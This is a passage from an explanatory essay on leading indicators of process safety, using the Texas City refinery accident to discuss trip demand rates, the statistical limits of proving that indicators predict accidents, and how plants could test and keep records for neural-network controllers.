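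A chief executive could see one ratio for the whole company and trace a high value to a plant, a process unit and then a single trip, although a low average can hide a high value for one trip.

Random variation is also a problem for individual trips. If a trip has 0.1 expected demands a year, its ratio of actual to expected demands in a single year is either 0 or at least 10. A hundred such trips would together have ten expected demands a year, but even if the analysis were exactly right, the actual count would usually be between 4 and 17, giving a scaled demand rate between 0.4 and 1.7. Unavailability is easier to measure over short periods because hours in bypass accumulate whether or not a demand occurs.

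Marszal acknowledged that his indicators miss accidents that follow directly from the initiating event, with no safeguard in between, such as a vessel bursting from undetected corrosion. Texas City was closer to the kind of accident he had in mind. High levels during start-up could have counted as demands, and the failed alarm and unreadable sight glass as unavailable safeguards. But someone would still have had to discover that the alarm had failed, which required the tests that the supervisor had stopped.

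### Evidence that indicators predict accidents

Support for these indicators comes more from accident investigations and reasoning about causes than from statistical proof. The tiers are based on the idea of a safety pyramid, with many small events at the bottom and a few disasters at the top. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016) explains that a rise in minor events might therefore mean a more serious one is imminent.

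A fall in the number of small events indicates a lower risk of large ones only if the two share causes. Suppose a plant has 100 small leaks a year from worn hose couplings, and a tower nearly overfills twice a year. New couplings could prevent 90 of the leaks, which would cut the total number of events by almost 90 per cent without changing the risk of overfilling. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, warns that lagging process safety figures will not necessarily predict future losses of control.

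A direct test of whether an indicator predicts major accidents would need a great deal of data. Researchers might sort plants into two equal groups by an indicator such as overdue repairs. If the better group had one major accident per thousand plant-years and the worse group had two, the researchers would need about 70 accidents, or roughly 47,000 plant-years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would mean following 1,000 plants for 47 years, during which equipment, staff and reporting rules would all change.

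Leaks and demands on safety systems are far more common than explosions, so researchers can more easily test whether an indicator predicts them. A positive result would support using the indicator, but applying it to explosions would still assume that leaks and explosions share causes. Setting a target for the indicator could also weaken the correlation, since managers whose bonuses depended on completed alarm tests would have a reason to sign for tests that nobody had finished.

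### Learned controllers and the accident record

No learned controller was involved at Texas City, but the false level reading would have been just as dangerous with one in control. A network trained to imitate the operators could also have learned to keep the outlet valve closed, as they did. They usually kept the level well above 50 per cent because they feared that a sudden drop would cut the flow to the furnace. The start-up procedure called for an automatic controller to hold the level at 50 per cent. That controller would probably have opened the valve, because even the false reading never fell below 78 per cent before the overflow began.

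Engineers can test for this in a simulator by feeding the network false but plausible readings, such as a level that falls while far more liquid enters the tower than leaves. Tracking prediction errors during operation would also help. Here the error is the gap between the level calculated from the flows and the transmitter's reading. The alarm for this gap should not depend on the network, which might have learned to ignore the gap.

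The investigation also suggests what records a plant should keep. CSB's investigators examined control-system data from the day of the explosion and from 19 start-ups over the previous five years. Most of those start-ups had departed from the written procedure, so the crew's actions that day were not an isolated lapse. To look for a similar pattern in a learned controller, investigators would need records of the exact version of the network in use, its inputs, the actions it proposed and the actions the plant carried out. Without these records, they might trace an accident to a closed valve but not learn why the controller had closed it.

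There appears to be no public investigation of a major industrial accident that names a learned controller as a cause. This is weak evidence that such controllers are safe. If 100 plants had each used one for two years, and each plant averaged one major accident per thousand years, the chance of no accident would be 82 per cent. If the controllers made accidents five times as frequent, the chance would still be 37 per cent.

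The lack of reports could also reflect how companies and investigators record events. They might attribute an incident to a faulty sensor or a slow operator without noting what kind of controller was running. If incident forms had a field for whether a learned controller was in charge, or had been shortly before, the lack of reports would be more informative.
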